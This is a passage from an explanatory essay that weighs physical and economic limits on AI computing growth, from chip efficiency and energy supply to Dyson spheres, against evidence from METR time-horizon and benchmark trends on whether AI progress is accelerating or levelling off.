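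Efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. At the slower rate, a 200-fold improvement takes 21 years, so CMOS chips would reach the limit around 2044. If the 200-fold estimate is ten times too high or too low, the date moves to 2035 or 2053, respectively.

If each operation erases ten bits, as Forethought assumes, a different kind of chip could become about three million times more energy-efficient than current chips before reaching the Landauer limit. Reversible computing might allow further gains.

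Chip production could grow until the energy supply ran out. Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Raising this to 10 to 30 per cent would be a hundredfold gain. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, and capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply that by another billion. The table shows the combined totals, with the time each would take at a constant pace.

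| What improves | Room for growth | Doublings | At one a year | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 10¹² | 40 | 40 years | 3.3 years |
| Software and chip technology | 10¹⁸ | 60 | 60 years | 5 years |
| All three, with energy captured on Earth | 10²³ | 76 | 76 years | 6.4 years |
| All three, with the Sun's whole output | 10³² | 106 | 106 years | 8.9 years |

These estimates easily allow for reading (c), a very large rise that levels off. Even the smallest is far larger than Modis's factor of 14. But they don't support the claim that limits are too distant to affect Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which implies 6.5 × 10³⁴ calculations per second.

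The world's electricity supply averages about 3.5 terawatts, so AI used between 3.5 and 10 gigawatts. At Forethought's figure of 10¹³ operations per joule for current chips, that much power supports at most about 10²³ operations per second. To reach Kurzweil's figure by 2045, computing capacity would have to grow about a trillionfold, through better hardware or more of it, which means doubling about every six months for 19 years.

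With CMOS chips at their estimated limit, meeting Kurzweil's forecast would take about 80 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. With chips at the Landauer limit and ten erasures per calculation, it would take about 2,200 terawatts. Forethought's assumptions allow AI between 1,000 and 3,000 terawatts on Earth, so this would be most of the supply or more than all of it. The forecast therefore depends on a successor to CMOS within two decades, and probably on reversible computing or power from space as well.

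The largest project for collecting power in space would be a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have studied how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how hard such technologies would be to build. The essay proposes choosing one technology, assuming the number and abilities of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would need to build it. It gives no estimate for a Dyson sphere.

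Epoch AI argues that engineering calculations are worth trying because they have sometimes worked long before anyone could build the machine. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Until someone does similar work for a Dyson sphere, the last factor of a billion in Forethought's total reflects the Sun's output rather than a forecast of what anyone could build.

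### What limits growth now

AI companies today face much lower limits. They need electricity, advanced processors, memory chips and buildings to put them in, all of which take time to produce. Only a few companies make the most advanced processors and memory, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Kressel adds that the most advanced chips are so expensive to develop that they pay off only in products that sell in large numbers, such as smartphones, or in large cloud-computing systems.

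A rough calculation suggests that electricity could become a problem for AI in about four years. Suppose AI computing as a whole grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed for the largest training runs, while chips double in efficiency every 2.7 years. AI's electricity use would then more than triple each year. Starting from Forethought's estimate, it would reach between 10 and 30 per cent of the present world supply in those four years. To sustain that growth, power companies would then have to expand the world's electricity supply far faster than they ever have.

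People can raise this supply limit by building more, but building can't raise the speed of light or lower the Landauer limit. Physics allows far more solar panels than exist today, and machines that need much less power. A human body runs on about 100 watts (If Anyone Builds It, *But won't we run out of data*), while a single AI accelerator draws about a kilowatt.

Supply limits mostly affect the pace of reading (c), because each round of growth takes at least as long as construction does. That minimum depends on who does the building. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will first direct human workers, making them about as productive as today's best or more so. This would enlarge the physical economy by a moderate factor before human labour reached its natural limits and robots had to take over. Epoch AI's essay cites an analysis by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power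 system and found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double it within weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, the 300,000-fold growth in Forethought's estimate for energy on Earth would take less than a year and a half, which is far faster than any existing industry has grown.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listed five factors that would slow even a very capable AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. An AI that designs a drug in a minute still has to wait for cells to grow. Amodei expected intelligence to get around most of these obstacles over time, but not the laws of physics. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), he has since called for slower AI development, so he evidently doesn't expect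 such obstacles to slow it enough on their own.

Demand for more computing power could also run out. Modis compared computers to cars, which people no longer want to go faster, and expected computing power to stop growing at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's figure of 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If he meant the world's total, that ceiling is only a few hundred times the combined computing power of today's AI chips, and demand shows no sign of running out.

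### Whether AI progress is levelling off

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the best-known trend in AI, METR's time horizon, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's horizon six months earlier was about 3 hours. If that figure is exact, the horizon was doubling somewhere between every six weeks, which would be a dramatic acceleration, and every eight months, which would be a slowdown.

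The range for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its abilities end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, notes that METR's plot stops with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A trend can therefore seem to level off because the test has too few hard tasks.

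Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the tests run out of hard enough tasks only because METR requires success half the time. If it required 80 or 95 per cent, the same tasks would still be hard enough to measure much further progress. He also points out that the tasks cover only software work.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits the same data with separate S-curves for AI models' basic abilities and their reasoning. It estimates that growth in basic abilities began to slow soon after September 2024 and that growth in reasoning will slow soon, followed by a plateau. The paper reports a better fit than METR's exponential but notes that its model has more parameters, so the comparison isn't rigorous. Its estimate of the ceiling for reasoning is also unreliable, because it is based on data from before any visible slowdown.

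Broader measures showed no plateau by late 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024.

METR examined Anthropic's data from August to October 2026, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research.

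METR warned that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic withheld the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But even a reliable 12-month forecast would be weak evidence about a ceiling that Forethought puts 40 or more doublings away.

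Evidence from everyday work suggests slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real work is messier. His data show that forecasts based on benchmarks can be much too steep, but over four months it is hard to tell a slow exponential from an S-curve that has begun to flatten.
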